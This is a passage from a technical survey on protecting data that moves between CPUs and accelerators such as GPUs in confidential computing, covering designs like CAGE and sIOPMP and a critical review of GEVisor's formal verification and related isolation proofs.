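StrongBox, a 2022 design for Arm devices with built-in GPUs, keeps the GPU driver out of the TCB. Its monitor checks each GPU task and then writes the start command itself (El-Hadedy, 2026, *WADJET*). The monitor relies on TrustZone, an older Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal and a secure world. CCA realms do not trust the secure world, so StrongBox cannot protect them without changes. Several of StrongBox's designers adapted the approach to CCA in CAGE (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*).

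CAGE depends on the fact that a driver can allocate memory and schedule tasks without seeing the user's data. A GPU task runs in six steps:

1. The user gives the untrusted driver the GPU program and a description of the data buffers. The user also sends signatures for both to the realm over a secure channel.
2. The driver prepares a "stub" task, which has the right structure but no sensitive data.
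3. The monitor checks the signatures, creates the real buffers inside the realm and fills them with the user's data. It checks the driver's page-table entries and builds a new page table that leads to the real buffers.
4. The monitor blocks access by other software and devices to the GPU's registers and the task's code, and replaces the stub with the real task.
5. It confirms that no hidden task is running on the GPU, then starts the real one.
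6. After the task ends, it clears the GPU's caches and returns the GPU to the driver. The results stay in the realm.

If the driver alters the GPU program in step 2, the signature no longer matches. If it supplies a page-table entry for another realm's memory, the monitor can reject the entry in step 3.

CCA treats an ordinary accelerator as part of the normal world, so the GPU could not normally read the real buffers. CAGE solves this by giving different components different granule protection tables. The same page of realm 1's data then has four entries:

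| Table | World listed for the page | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Realm | Host software cannot access it |
| Other devices | Realm | They cannot access it |
| GPU, during realm 1's task | Normal | The GPU can access it |
| GPU, during realm 2's task | Root | The GPU cannot access it |

The monitor changes the GPU's table between tasks, so even a malicious GPU program in realm 2 cannot read realm 1's data from main memory.

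The CAGE prototype added 1,301 lines of code for the GPU and 140 more for an FPGA. Wang and colleagues used Arm's simulator for the CCA functions and also used a development board with a Mali GPU and an FPGA. The overhead was 0.58% to 5.31% on the GPU and 9.61% to 16.30% on the FPGA. These overheads are much lower than ACAI's, but the two teams used different hardware and methods, so the difference does not show that CAGE is faster.

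The Mali GPU has no memory of its own and keeps everything in main memory, which granule protection tables cover. The tables do not cover a data-centre GPU's own memory, where it keeps weights and prompts. They do not cover the FPGA's memory either, so CAGE blocks MMIO access while the protected application is using the FPGA, then erases the FPGA's memory. That might also work for a data-centre GPU, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

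### Checks in separate hardware

Some designs move the checks out of the processor's software. According to El-Hadedy, ccAI puts a controller between the host and an unmodified accelerator, where it filters and checks every PCI Express packet for a confidential virtual machine. El-Hadedy points out that the controller forwards each packet as soon as it has checked it. Part of a job can therefore reach the accelerator before a later packet fails its check.

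El-Hadedy's own design, WADJET, checks a whole job before any of it reaches the accelerator. A matrix multiplication on the accelerator tested takes 12 register writes, which give the locations and sizes of the matrices and then start the work. A separate trusted authority encrypts and numbers each approved set of 12. A hardware gate verifies the complete set and checks that its number is new before making the writes. This stops a hostile driver from combining parts of two approved jobs or repeating an old one. A rule that only limits who may access the registers would not detect either attack.

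El-Hadedy tested the WADJET gate with a language model on a small FPGA. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs that had been altered or sent twice. It delayed the start of each job by about 10 microseconds. WADJET is for embedded chips, not confidential virtual machines, and leaves the protection of data in memory to other systems.

### sIOPMP: raising the limit on regions

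IOMMUs and granule protection tables work in whole pages, whereas a region table can give the exact start and length of a buffer. But hardware can hold only a limited number of regions. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *sIOPMP* that TrustZone supports 16 regions, while a modern device may spread one DMA transfer over as many as 1,024 separate buffers.

The researchers started from IOPMP, a design for processors that use RISC-V, an open alternative to Intel's and Arm's architectures. IOPMP compares each DMA request with a list of regions in order of priority, and the first match determines whether the request may proceed. In a simple circuit, the result for each entry depends on the result for the previous entry, so a longer list takes longer to check, and eventually the chip has to run at a lower clock speed. On the test platform, the simple circuit ran at the full 60 MHz with up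 to 128 entries but could not work with 1,024.

sIOPMP makes two changes to the circuit. It compares entries in pairs, then compares the winners in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 entries instead of about 1,000 steps. It also divides the work into stages, so that one request can enter the first stage while an earlier one is in the next. With three stages, the circuit ran at full speed with more than 1,024 entries.

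The original design also supported only 64 device identifiers, which is too few when one physical device can present itself as many virtual ones. sIOPMP keeps the entries of busy devices in the checking unit and those of rarely used devices in protected memory. When a rarely used device makes a request, a small trusted monitor loads its entries. Loading eight entries took 341 CPU cycles. But a busy device that the monitor wrongly treated as rarely used lost 85% of its throughput when another device made one request for every ten of its own.

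sIOPMP needed only 1.9% more FPGA logic to support over 1,024 entries. In a worst-case test of 64 consecutive reads, two-stage checking raised the total time from 1,510 cycles to 1,575. sIOPMP reduced network bandwidth by less than 3%, compared with 23% to 24% for bounce buffers and 20% to 38% for a strictly configured IOMMU. The IOMMU reduced bandwidth because the system had to discard cached translations each time it withdrew a buffer. The comparison is indirect, since sIOPMP ran on a simulated RISC-V chip and the others ran on Intel and AMD servers. Feng and colleagues also modelled sIOPMP's delays in software on the Intel server.

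sIOPMP suits network cards well because they use many small buffers, each for a short time. An AI server that keeps its model on the GPU would probably gain less. Feng and colleagues tested network traffic and a data-caching service but did not report speed for a GPU workload. sIOPMP also checks only DMA, so a complete system would need other protection for MMIO and for the GPU's own memory.

### Who keeps the table

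| Design | Who keeps the table | Hardware it needs | Is the driver trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | Security monitor below the driver | SEV-SNP and a trusted MMIO path; unmodified GPU | No |
| ACAI | RMM and root-world monitor | CCA, encrypted PCI Express and an accelerator with its own protection | Yes, inside the realm |
| StrongBox | TrustZone monitor | Existing Arm devices with built-in GPUs | No |
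| CAGE | Root-world monitor | CCA; unmodified accelerator | No |
| sIOPMP | Checking unit, which a small monitor sets up | New unit on the processor chip | Not on the host; each protected system runs its own |

Keeping the driver out of the TCB makes a design harder to move to new hardware. Honeycomb's monitor needs a model of one GPU's startup and page tables, and its validator has to analyze that GPU's machine code. CAGE's monitor must be written for the way each accelerator stores its tasks. A new GPU could require changes to all this trusted code, and the manufacturer might not publish the necessary details. ACAI avoids most of this work by trusting the driver and requiring the accelerator to protect its own memory. GPU manufacturers are in the best position to build this protection, because they can change the device and already have the specifications.

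## The formal verification of GEVisor

A hypervisor that runs well may still give the wrong program access to a buffer. Tests can try only some of the possible accesses, whereas a formal proof can cover all of them within a precise model of the system. Wu and colleagues proved security properties of a specification, a mathematical description of what GEVisor should do, and ran an automatic checker on its C code. They call GEVisor "formally verified", and the strength of that claim depends on what they proved and about which parts of the system.

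### Noninterference in two runs

The property chosen for verifying GEVisor is noninterference. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) divides a program's inputs and outputs into public and secret ones, and defines noninterference as the requirement that public outputs do not depend on secret inputs. A single run cannot reveal such a dependence, so the paper treats noninterference as a property of pairs of runs.

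Suppose a hostile GPU driver tries to read page 0x12201, which belongs to an enclave's buffer. The driver's request is a public input, the number stored on the page is a secret input, and the error code the driver receives is a public output. A correct handler always returns code 0, but a faulty one returns code 1 if the number is above 100.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Public input | Read page 0x12201 | Read page 0x12201 |
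| Secret input | 7 | 250 |
| Public output, correct handler | Code 0 | Code 0 |
| Public output, faulty handler | Code 0 | Code 1 |

Both handlers refuse the access, so a test of whether the driver can read the page would miss the leak. Proving noninterference for the correct handler requires showing that, for every request, its output is the same for any two secrets.

Integrity is the same idea in the other direction. Trusted outputs must not depend on untrusted inputs, so nothing the driver holds or does may change what the enclave gets.

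### Three observers and one theorem

Wu and colleagues state each of GEVisor's security properties from the viewpoint of an observer. If two states of the machine look the same to the observer before one of GEVisor's handlers runs, they must still look the same afterwards.

| Property | Observer | What may differ between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Hostile GPU driver | The enclave's secrets |
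| Integrity | The enclave, through its GPU buffers | The state of untrusted software |
| Context isolation | One GPU context | The state of other contexts |

The theorems cover two handlers, one for EPT violations and one for asynchronous hypercalls. The integrity theorem is:

∀ (s₁, m₁), (s₂, m₂), (s₁′, m₁′), (s₂′, m₂′):

(s₁, m₁) ≅ (s₂, m₂) ∧ handler(s₁, m₁, s₁′, m₁′) ∧ handler(s₂, m₂, s₂′, m₂′) ⟹ (s₁′, m₁′) ≅ (s₂′, m₂′)

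| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀ | For all |
| s | The state of the machine during a GPU access |
| m | The MRtable, GEVisor's list of which enclave owns which buffer |
| 1 and 2 | The first and second run |
| ′ | The value after the handler returns |
| handler(s, m, s′, m′) | A handler that starts with s and m returns with s′ and m′ |
| ≅ | Looks the same to the enclave (the paper adds the subscript encGPU) |
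| ∧ | And |
| ⟹ | Implies |

If two states look the same to the enclave and a handler runs in each, the resulting states also look the same to the enclave. The confidentiality theorem uses the driver's relation instead of the enclave's. The isolation theorem uses a GPU context's relation and replaces the MRtable with the ownership table, which lists each context's memory.

### What "looks the same" means

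The theorem is only as strong as the relation ≅, because a handler can introduce any difference that ≅ allows without violating the theorem.

The printed definition makes two MRtable entries equivalent if both pass at least one of four tests: CPU state, MMIO page, DMA buffer page, or enclave ID. Each test is a name followed by a question mark. In Dafny, the verification language that Wu and colleagues used, this notation tests what kind of value something is. It does not compare contents. These two entries are therefore equivalent:

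| | Entry in run 1 | Entry in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | DMA buffer page | DMA buffer page |
| Enclave | 1 | 1 |
| Virtual address | 0x00400000 | 0x00400000 |
| Physical address | 0x12200000 | 0x12800000 |

Suppose 0x12200000 is the enclave's real buffer and 0x12800000 is ordinary memory that the operating system can read. A faulty handler could replace the first address with the second whenever the driver requested it. The enclave's table would then depend on the driver's behaviour, which integrity should rule out. But both entries would still be DMA buffer pages, so the theorem as printed would hold.

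The enclave ID test may weaken the relation further. Every row of the MRtable has an enclave ID, so if the test checks only whether an entry has one, any two rows are equivalent and the theorem holds for any handler that preserves the table's format. The printed relation for GPU contexts has the same form and doesn't require the two context IDs to match.

This does not fit the prose, where Wu and colleagues write that the relation describes entries that look the same to the enclave when they are outside its address space. Comparing only kinds makes sense for those entries, because the enclave should not see what is in other programs' pages. For the enclave's own entries, integrity requires the addresses and contents to match.

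GEVisor's published definition is probably missing a part found in Komodo, an earlier verified monitor for enclaves on Arm processors. The first part of Komodo's definition compares pages outside the enclave, mostly by kind, and closely resembles GEVisor's. The second requires both states to have the same free pages and the same enclave pages, with identical contents in the enclave pages. Komodo's theorem uses this second relation. Wu and colleagues print only a counterpart of the first and use it in their theorem, although this counterpart relates single table entries and the theorem needs a relation between whole states.

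The published relation may be a shortened version of a stronger one in GEVisor's Dafny files. The paper describes the driver's relation as similar but does not print it. Confidentiality depends on that relation including everything the driver can observe, such as error codes, registers and unprotected memory.

Practical systems also have to release some information. GEVisor's driver can see when an enclave requests a buffer and how large it is, and either might depend on secret data. Komodo's proof has explicit exceptions for the few facts an enclave may reveal. Wu and colleagues list none, so it is unclear whether their model permits these releases or omits them.

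### The specification in Dafny

A programmer using Dafny states what must be true before and after each operation. Dafny turns these conditions into logical formulas, which Z3, an automatic solver, tries to prove.

Wu and colleagues first modelled the memory that the CPU and GPU share. The model's state consists of a queue of DMA writes for each CPU thread, the shared memory, and a list of reads and writes for each GPU context. The model includes the queues because on real hardware a write may reach memory some time after the program issues it. A CPU write takes the first entry from a queue and updates the shared memory. A GPU write does the same from a context's list. A "fence" step holds back later operations until the current GPU transfer is complete.

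They then specified the two handlers and proved that each keeps the tables consistent. For instance, the MRtable must contain the correct enclave ID, and all address pairs from one page table must belong to the same address space. These examples do not include a rule against two enclaves' buffers sharing a physical page.

Wu and colleagues proved the security theorems by comparing two runs that start from related states and showing, one handler step at a time, that the runs end in related states. They adapted this method from GPUVerify, a tool that looks for errors in GPU programs, and used it to reduce operations on several cores to one sequential program. GPUVerify analyses threads that all run the same program, whereas GEVisor, the enclave and the operating system run different programs on different cores. Wu and colleagues do not explain why the reduction still covers every order in which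 the steps of these programs could occur.

The model simplifies address translation by making an address's validity depend only on the address itself. This makes the proof easier, because a valid address stays valid whatever else changes in the machine's state. But when a hostile operating system redirects a registered buffer by editing the page table, the virtual address stays the same, so the model cannot represent the change in mapping that makes the attack work.

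### Attackers who only watch

The proof covers the machine only at the beginning and end of each GPU access. Wu and colleagues justify this by assuming that attackers can only observe, because GEVisor would detect an active attack.

GEVisor's proof is close to circular because it assumes that active attacks are detected, so it cannot be evidence that GEVisor detects them. GEVisor's main purpose is to stop such attacks, which include an operating system editing page tables or sending its own GPU commands.

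Komodo makes the same simplification with better justification. Its monitor runs on one core, so an attacker on that core cannot run at the same time as the monitor. The operating system can run on another core, but it cannot reach protected memory, and the monitor never writes to unprotected memory. GEVisor, by contrast, has its buffers in ordinary memory while other cores are running, and its asynchronous hypercalls let the enclave continue before GEVisor has checked its request.

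The theorem covers execution only until the handler returns, so it does not cover the moment afterward when the untrusted host process could read a newly opened buffer before resuming the enclave.

### Turning two runs into one

At the second level, Wu and colleagues checked the C code with CBMC, a bounded model checker. CBMC unrolls each loop a limited number of times, converts the program and its assertions into one logical formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that makes an assertion fail. If the solver finds one, CBMC reports it as a counterexample.

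Noninterference is a property of two runs of a program, whereas an assertion can check only one. Self-composition, the method of Barthe and colleagues, solves this by appending a copy of the program, with all the copy's variables renamed, so that one run of the combined program contains two runs of the original.

Here is the faulty handler from the earlier example, with the page number added to its error code. The function any() stands for a value that the checker may choose freely, and (secret > 100) equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

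```
1  secret = any();   secret2 = any();
2  page = any();     page2 = page;
3  reply = page + (secret > 100);
4  reply2 = page2 + (secret2 > 100);
5  assert(reply == reply2);
```

Line 1 allows the secrets to differ, and line 2 makes the public inputs equal. Line 3 is the original program, and line 4 is its renamed copy. Line 5 requires the public outputs to be equal.

The checker might choose 7 and 250 as the secrets and 5 as the page. The replies are then 5 and 6, so the assertion fails, which exposes the leak. If the programmer removes the comparisons with 100 from lines 3 and 4, no values can make the assertion fail. With 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁹⁶ combinations of the two secrets and the page, but the solver can rule them all out by reasoning about the formula instead of trying each one.

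The leaking program would pass if line 5 asserted only that both replies were numbers. Similarly, a relation that compares only the kinds of table entries can miss a leak through their contents. Wu and colleagues do not print the assertions they added to GEVisor, so a reader cannot tell whether the assertions compare contents.

Self-composition also doubles the amount of code to analyse. *Lazy Self-composition for Security Verification* (Yang, Vizel and colleagues, 2018) proposed making the copy gradually instead of duplicating the whole program at the start.

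### Nineteen conditions in 16 seconds

CBMC checked GEVisor in 16 seconds using 32 MB of memory. Before solving, it reduced the program to 192 assignments, which give variables their values, and 19 verification conditions, the claims it had to prove.

These numbers are small for a hypervisor of 3,800 lines. A useful comparison is XMHF, a framework for building small hypervisors, which Vasudevan, Chaki and colleagues (2013), in *Design, Implementation and Verification of an eXtensible and Modular Hypervisor Framework*, also checked with CBMC. Both teams report the same kinds of figures:

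| | GEVisor | XMHF |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 3,800 in total | 5,208 checked by CBMC |
| Assignments | 192 | 1,654 |
| Verification conditions | 19 | 111 |
| Clauses in the solver's formula | 21,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Time | 16 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Memory | 32 MB | 1.9 GB |
| Deliberately inserted errors | 2 | 10 |

GEVisor has about one assignment for every 20 lines of code, compared with one for every three in XMHF. If GEVisor's 192 assignments include the renamed copy, each run has only about 96. The count depends on coding style and on how often CBMC unrolls each loop, so it does not measure coverage exactly. Still, the low ratio suggests that CBMC analysed a few central functions, perhaps the comparisons with the MRtable, and discarded most of the program as unreachable. Wu and colleagues do not say which functions remained, or whether the check included code from Bareflank,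 the kit they used to build GEVisor.

Some of the 19 conditions probably concern memory safety rather than noninterference. When the researchers inserted an invalid pointer, the number rose to 21, which suggests that CBMC automatically generated extra conditions for the pointer.

The other error they inserted was a logical mistake that violated one of their assertions. They write that CBMC verified the hypervisor successfully "in all cases", presumably meaning that it detected both errors. This is evidence that the tool was working, but it doesn't show that the assertions would catch a leak, since the researchers chose a mistake they knew would violate one. A better test would be to insert a leak like the one in line 3, or to remove one of GEVisor's three access checks.

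Vasudevan and colleagues had an easier goal, verifying only that less privileged software cannot change the hypervisor's own memory. They left secrecy for future work because covert channels make it harder to define what an attacker can do. But they print their main assertions, so a reader can judge what a successful CBMC check means. For example, one assertion comes before every statement that changes a page's permissions and requires the page to be outside the hypervisor's memory.

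Recent work on Intel's TDX Module, the trusted firmware that isolates Intel's confidential virtual machines, gives another reason to ask how much of GEVisor CBMC verified. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien and colleagues, 2026) turned 22 of the module's 108 interface functions into 418 verification tasks. Six tools, including CBMC, had up to an hour of processor time for each task. Together they solved about 59% of the tasks, and CBMC solved 117.

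Beyer and colleagues also placed markers in the code to see how far each analysis got. About 30% of the markers at the start of functions were beyond the reach of every tool. An assertion after an unreached marker provides no assurance, because the tool never examines it. All the unreached markers followed loops over a table of physical memory. They left noninterference for future work because the tools were not ready for it. GEVisor is much smaller than the TDX Module, so an automatic check of noninterference may be feasible there, but similar markers would help show what the 16-second run covered.

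### The gap between specification and code

Wu and colleagues wrote GEVisor's C code to follow its Dafny specification, but they do not report proving that the code always behaves as specified. Beyer and colleagues warn that an implementation can contain security bugs even when its design has a formal proof.

Suppose the specification compares two complete physical addresses, but a programmer stores them in 32-bit variables. The code would then drop the leading 1 from 0x112201000 and treat it as the same address as 0x12201000. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so addresses of this length occur. The Dafny proof would remain correct, and CBMC would detect the mistake only if an assertion depended on the missing digit.

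The page-table walker is the most important code that CBMC did not verify. It finds the physical address of each buffer, which determines the pages that GEVisor protects. A bounded checker could not handle its loops over the entire MRtable, so Wu and colleagues audited them by hand. If CBMC unrolled such a loop eight times, for instance, it would miss a mistake that appeared only at the ninth entry.

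Manual audits are common in this work. Vasudevan and colleagues audited 422 lines of C and 388 lines of assembly, including loops over page tables, and describe what they looked for. Wu and colleagues do not say how many lines they audited or which properties they checked.

Other parts of the system are outside the published theorems, and each could undermine GEVisor's protection:

| Part | Why the theorems do not cover it | Possible failure |
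|---|---|---|
| PCI configuration checks | A different kind of trap triggers them | Operating system moves a network card to the GPU's addresses |
| IOMMU | The memory model includes no devices besides the GPU | Another device reads the DMA buffer |
| Launch code and firmware | The researchers trust them | A bug gives an attacker control before GEVisor starts |
| Enclave runtime | It runs outside GEVisor | It fails to report an exit, so a buffer stays open |
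| GPU | The memory model has no GPU page tables | Hostile driver maps a victim's page into another context |

The last row limits what the context isolation theorem proves. Wu and colleagues identify changes to the GPU's page tables as one of three main attacks on the system. Their memory model starts with a separate list of accesses for each context, so it has no step in which the driver merges two contexts' memory. The theorem therefore covers GEVisor's handling of its ownership table, but does not establish that the GPU keeps the contexts apart.

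Publishing the proof files would settle several of these questions. The README in Wu's public code repository lists an installation command and the test hardware, but has no instructions for repeating the Dafny or CBMC checks. By contrast, according to Microsoft's *Komodo* page, that project's specification, prototype and proofs are available.

### The statement that has been proved

The Dafny result supports this statement about the specification:

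If either of GEVisor's two handlers runs from each of two states that are alike under a chosen relation, the resulting states are also alike under that relation. This holds in a model that simplifies address translation and assumes no active attack during a GPU access.

As printed, the relation compares the kinds of table entries but not their addresses or contents. If the Dafny files contain a stronger relation, the result is stronger too.

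The CBMC result is narrower. It shows that 19 conditions hold in the part of the C code that CBMC analysed, which excludes the page-table walker's loops.

Neither result proves that other software cannot read or change an enclave's data on its way to the GPU. Someone sending model weights or private prompts through GEVisor would have to rely on its design, the hand audit and the trusted components around the hypervisor for that protection.

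## Other formal proofs of device isolation

No published proof connects GEVisor's specification to its C code. Researchers have proved that connection for several other systems, but most of their proofs leave out devices. *An I/O Separation Model for Formal Verification of Kernel Implementations* (Yu, Gligor and Jia, 2021) covers both code and devices.

### Authorizing transfers instead of addresses

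Yu and colleagues start from the problem that a hostile driver can break isolation by configuring its device to interfere with other devices' transfers. This is possible even if the driver is confined to its own part of the system and the device's firmware isn't malicious.

Their separation policy therefore states which transfers between programs and devices are authorized and does not depend on particular hardware. Such a policy can rule out the MMIO mapping attack, which passes every address check, because the policy concerns where the data ends up.

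The researchers wrote the policy in Dafny and connected it to a real design by refinement. A detailed system refines an abstract one if it can do nothing that the abstract one could not. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, write this as:

A ⊑ C ≡ ∀ s, as: execution(C, s, as) ⊆ execution(A, s, as)

Here, *A* is the abstract system, *C* is the detailed one, *s* is a starting state and *as* is a sequence of operations. *Execution* gives the set of observable states that a system can reach. If *A* can never reach a state with an unauthorized transfer, neither can *C*.

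Yu and colleagues refined their model to the design of the Wimpy kernel, a small program that gives applications isolated access to devices. They then specified the kernel's implementation and automatically generated assembly code with a proof that it is correct. This removes the need to translate the specification into code by hand, a step where a programmer might store an address in too few bits. They also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the original Wimpy kernel's design and code.

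### The Wimpy kernel

The kernel's name comes from *Dancing with Giants* (Zhou, Yu and Gligor, 2014), which calls large operating systems "giants" and small, verifiable applications "wimps". A wimp is too small to include its own file system or device management, so it has to use the giant's services and check the results.

The patent *Method and apparatus for on-demand isolated I/O channels for secure applications* (Gligor, Zhou and Yu, 2019) describes the design in detail. The operating system normally controls every device. When a protected application needs one, the operating system sets it up and hands it to the Wimpy kernel, which checks the settings, gives the application exclusive use of the device, and returns it afterwards. A micro-hypervisor underneath keeps the memory of the Wimpy kernel and the application separate from the operating system's.

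The kernel stays small in two ways. The operating system does complicated work, such as setting up all the devices on a bus, if the kernel can check the result with much less code. Driver code moves into the application, and the kernel checks only the operations that could affect others.

For example, an application that uses a USB device writes its own transfer descriptors, which tell the USB controller which device to address and which memory to use. The kernel copies each descriptor into its own memory, where the application cannot change it. The kernel then checks that the device and the memory belong to the application before passing the copy to the controller.

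The Wimpy kernel prototype has 3,537 lines of code, 2,144 of them for USB. It leaves out more than 99% of Linux's USB code. The micro-hypervisor has another 25,211 lines, so a proof of the Wimpy kernel alone would cover only about an eighth of the trusted software beneath the application.

### Two keyboards with one address

USB shows why checking the operating system's work can be difficult. Each device has one of 127 addresses. Before USB 3.0, software assigned these addresses, and the hardware kept no record that the kernel could check. A hostile operating system could therefore give a device under its control the same address as the protected device.

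Gligor and colleagues tried this with two Dell keyboards. The SK8115 was the protected device and the L100 was the attacker's.

| Action | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the device to identify itself | The SK8115 always replied first | The L100 stayed hidden |
| Turn on the caps-lock light | Both lights came on | The L100 could receive the application's data |
| Read keystrokes | Keystrokes from both keyboards arrived | The L100 could insert false input |

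An IOMMU would not prevent this attack, because both keyboards exchange data with the computer through the same USB controller, which performs the DMA for both.

A hidden device could also be asleep during the kernel's check and wake up later. A USB network adapter, for instance, can wake when it receives a special packet. The kernel's defence against both attacks has four steps:

1. It monitors the USB hubs on the path to the protected device for wake-up signals.
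2. It suspends every hub port that does not lead to a protected device.
3. It tries all 127 addresses and rejects the setup if any other device is active.
4. It suspends each device on the path and sends a command to that device's address. A reply must come from a hidden device, so the check fails.

In the keyboard test, step 4 would put the SK8115 to sleep, and the L100 would reveal itself by replying.

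Gligor and colleagues argue informally that these steps are sufficient if devices follow the USB 2.0 specification. They warn that some controllers have extra functions, such as recording recent transfers for debugging, which would need separate checks. The original designers already had a defence against the two USB attacks, but Yu and colleagues later discovered other flaws, which shows that careful designers can overlook problems that a formal model exposes.

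The corresponding check for PCI devices, such as GPUs, is simpler because the bridges store the layout of the bus in registers. The kernel first stops the operating system from changing PCI configuration space. It then visits every possible device on each bus and checks that no device's address range overlaps another's. This check would detect two devices at the same address, as in the MMIO mapping attack. But the prototype handled only USB 2.0 devices, so it did not test the method on a GPU.

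### Memory isolation down to machine code

A proof about source code does not show that the compiler translated the code correctly. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) avoids this problem by extending a proof of memory isolation to machine code. The hypervisor runs Linux on an Arm processor and lets Linux manage some of its own memory settings under supervision. Nemati proved isolation for an abstract model, then used refinement and partly automatic tools to show that the machine code has the same property.

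The same thesis describes an attack that defeats proofs of this kind. The attack worked even though the machine code matched the original model, because that model omitted caches, the small, fast memories in which a processor keeps copies of recently used data. Programs that are otherwise isolated share these caches, so an attacker could learn about another program's data by measuring that program's effects on them. Nemati proposed countermeasures and a way to repair the proof by including data caches in the statement of security.

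Nemati's work focuses on memory and caches rather than devices, and is limited to single-core processors. Accelerators would make modelling harder because they have their own caches, command queues and copy engines. A correct proof could still miss a leak if its model left out any of these.

### seL4 without direct memory access

Weiser and Werner recommended the seL4 kernel as a trusted hypervisor for SGXIO. Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 controls the flow of information between partitions, the separate groups of programs it runs. If the policy lets partition 1 send data to partition 2 but not the reverse, nothing partition 2 does may affect what partition 1 can observe. This property is a form of noninterference that allows permitted flows.

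The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the code refines an abstract specification, so Murray and colleagues could prove the security property for the specification and carry it over to the code. They estimate that this reduced the effort to about a tenth. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, startup code and hardware were correct, though later work on seL4 extended the proofs to the compiled program.

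seL4's theorem has two conditions that exclude most of what an accelerator does. No device may use DMA, and partitions may not receive interrupts, because interrupts could carry information between them. Drivers must instead read a device's status repeatedly. In the matrix example, the GPU fetches its input by DMA, so the theorem would not apply to a machine running that program. A hostile driver might tell the GPU to read another partition's memory without contradicting the proof. Murray and colleagues suggested that IOMMUs might allow the ban on DMA to be relaxed.

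Their proof also does not cover timing channels or machines with more than one processor. To keep partitions apart, they had to extend seL4's scheduler so that partitions run in a fixed order for fixed lengths of time. During the proof, they found no information-flow problems that required changes to the code, but they identified several functions that partitions must not use to communicate. One of these functions deletes a capability, a token that gives a program access to something the kernel manages. The deletion can have effects that another partition can observe.

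### SeKVM and the moment between two writes

*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes SeKVM, a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor for Arm processors. Cloud servers need many processor cores and devices that use DMA, and SeKVM's design includes both. KVM and the Linux kernel together have more than 2 million lines of code, too many to verify directly. The researchers therefore moved the functions that control access to virtual machines' data into a core of about 3,800 lines, called KCore. The rest, including Linux, runs with fewer privileges and is untrusted.

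A proof in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, shows that KCore protects the secrecy and integrity of each virtual machine's data. The theorem covers anything the untrusted part might do through KCore's interface. A bug in Linux's own code therefore cannot break this protection, though it can stop a virtual machine from running.

Noninterference would normally forbid a virtual machine from sending even encrypted data through an untrusted device, because the device would receive something that depends on a secret. Li and colleagues allow this in their proof by replacing the encrypted data with numbers that come from a "data oracle" and do not depend on other virtual machines' behaviour. The theorem does not protect a virtual machine that reveals its own secrets, for example by sending a private prompt unencrypted.

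Having several processor cores creates a further problem. Suppose virtual machine N asks for its guest page 0x12345, and KCore intends to map this to the free host page 0x2B7C1. The next host page, 0x2B7C2, belongs to virtual machine M. A correct function writes the new mapping once, but a faulty one first writes the wrong page number and then corrects it:

| Time | Mapping with correct code | Mapping with faulty code |
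|---|---|---|
| Before the change | None | None |
| After the first write | 0x2B7C1 | 0x2B7C2 |
| After the second write | No second write | 0x2B7C1 |

Both functions produce the same final table, so both would pass a proof that compares only the final results. But virtual machine N may be running on another core, which can use the wrong mapping to read M's data before the second write. KCore's software lock does not prevent this, because the hardware that translates addresses reads the table without waiting for the lock.

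Li and colleagues record each change as a separate event and do not let the proof combine changes that another core could observe, so their method rejects the faulty function. GEVisor's proof would miss such a mistake because it covers the machine only before and after each GPU access. The same danger applies to an IOMMU's tables, since a device could use a wrong mapping while it exists.

The researchers found most of the bugs in their first version while proving noninterference, not while proving that the code matched its specification. In those cases the code followed the specification, but the specification was insecure.

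SeKVM's threat model includes attackers who use devices they control for malicious DMA. The hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct access to a physical device and relies on the IOMMU to restrict the device's memory accesses. This makes SeKVM much more relevant to accelerators than seL4's original proof. But KCore does not include a GPU's firmware or internal page tables, so two virtual machines sharing a GPU would still depend on the GPU to keep their data apart. Li and colleagues also exclude side channels and trust the compiler, Coq and their hardware model.

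### A model of AMD's confidential virtual machines

For confidential virtual machines, a proof has to cover the processor's protection instead of the host's hypervisor. In *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Weerasena, Das (who works at AMD) and Mishra modelled AMD's protection for virtual machines, including encrypted memory, protected processor registers, and SEV-SNP's checks on memory pages. They checked confidentiality, integrity and availability properties using Rosette, a language that can pass questions about a program to an automatic solver.

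Weerasena and colleagues explicitly leave out SEV-TIO, AMD's extension for trusted devices, so their results do not establish that a GPU can safely read a virtual machine's private memory. They built the model from AMD's specification, focusing on behaviour a guest can observe, and did not verify AMD's firmware or circuits. The BREAKFAST attack changed how data is routed inside the chip, a detail that such a model would probably omit.

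Weerasena and colleagues cite similar work on the life cycle of Intel's TDX virtual machines and on memory isolation in Arm's TrustZone. These results help protect the CPU's side of an AI system, but a full proof would also have to describe the device and its connection to the CPU.

### Adding the device to the proof

Researchers have begun to model devices too. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (Haglund, 2022) presents general isolation theorems for DMA controllers, the hardware that moves data between devices and memory. To apply the theorems to a particular controller, a user has to prove only the conditions specific to it. Haglund tested the approach on a USB device's controller. The same approach might work for a GPU's copy engine, which does a similar job, but this would first require an exact description of the engine's behavior.

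*A Formal Specification of the NOVA Microhypervisor's ABI*, by Dang, Swasey and colleagues, describes how NOVA, a small hypervisor, should control memory and devices, including DMA permissions and IOMMUs. It assumes that devices follow standards such as PCI but otherwise allows them to behave in any way. The parts about device mappings and page-table updates were unfinished at release. The specification also does not prove that NOVA's code follows it.

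*Verified ZynqMP DMA Driver in Concurrent Separation Logic* (Stewart and Malecha, 2025) presents a verified C++ driver for a DMA engine. The proof uses a logic for programs that share memory. Researchers had earlier verified drivers for a serial port and a USB keyboard. These examples show that proofs can cover real drivers, including their interaction with hardware, but all three devices are much simpler than a GPU.

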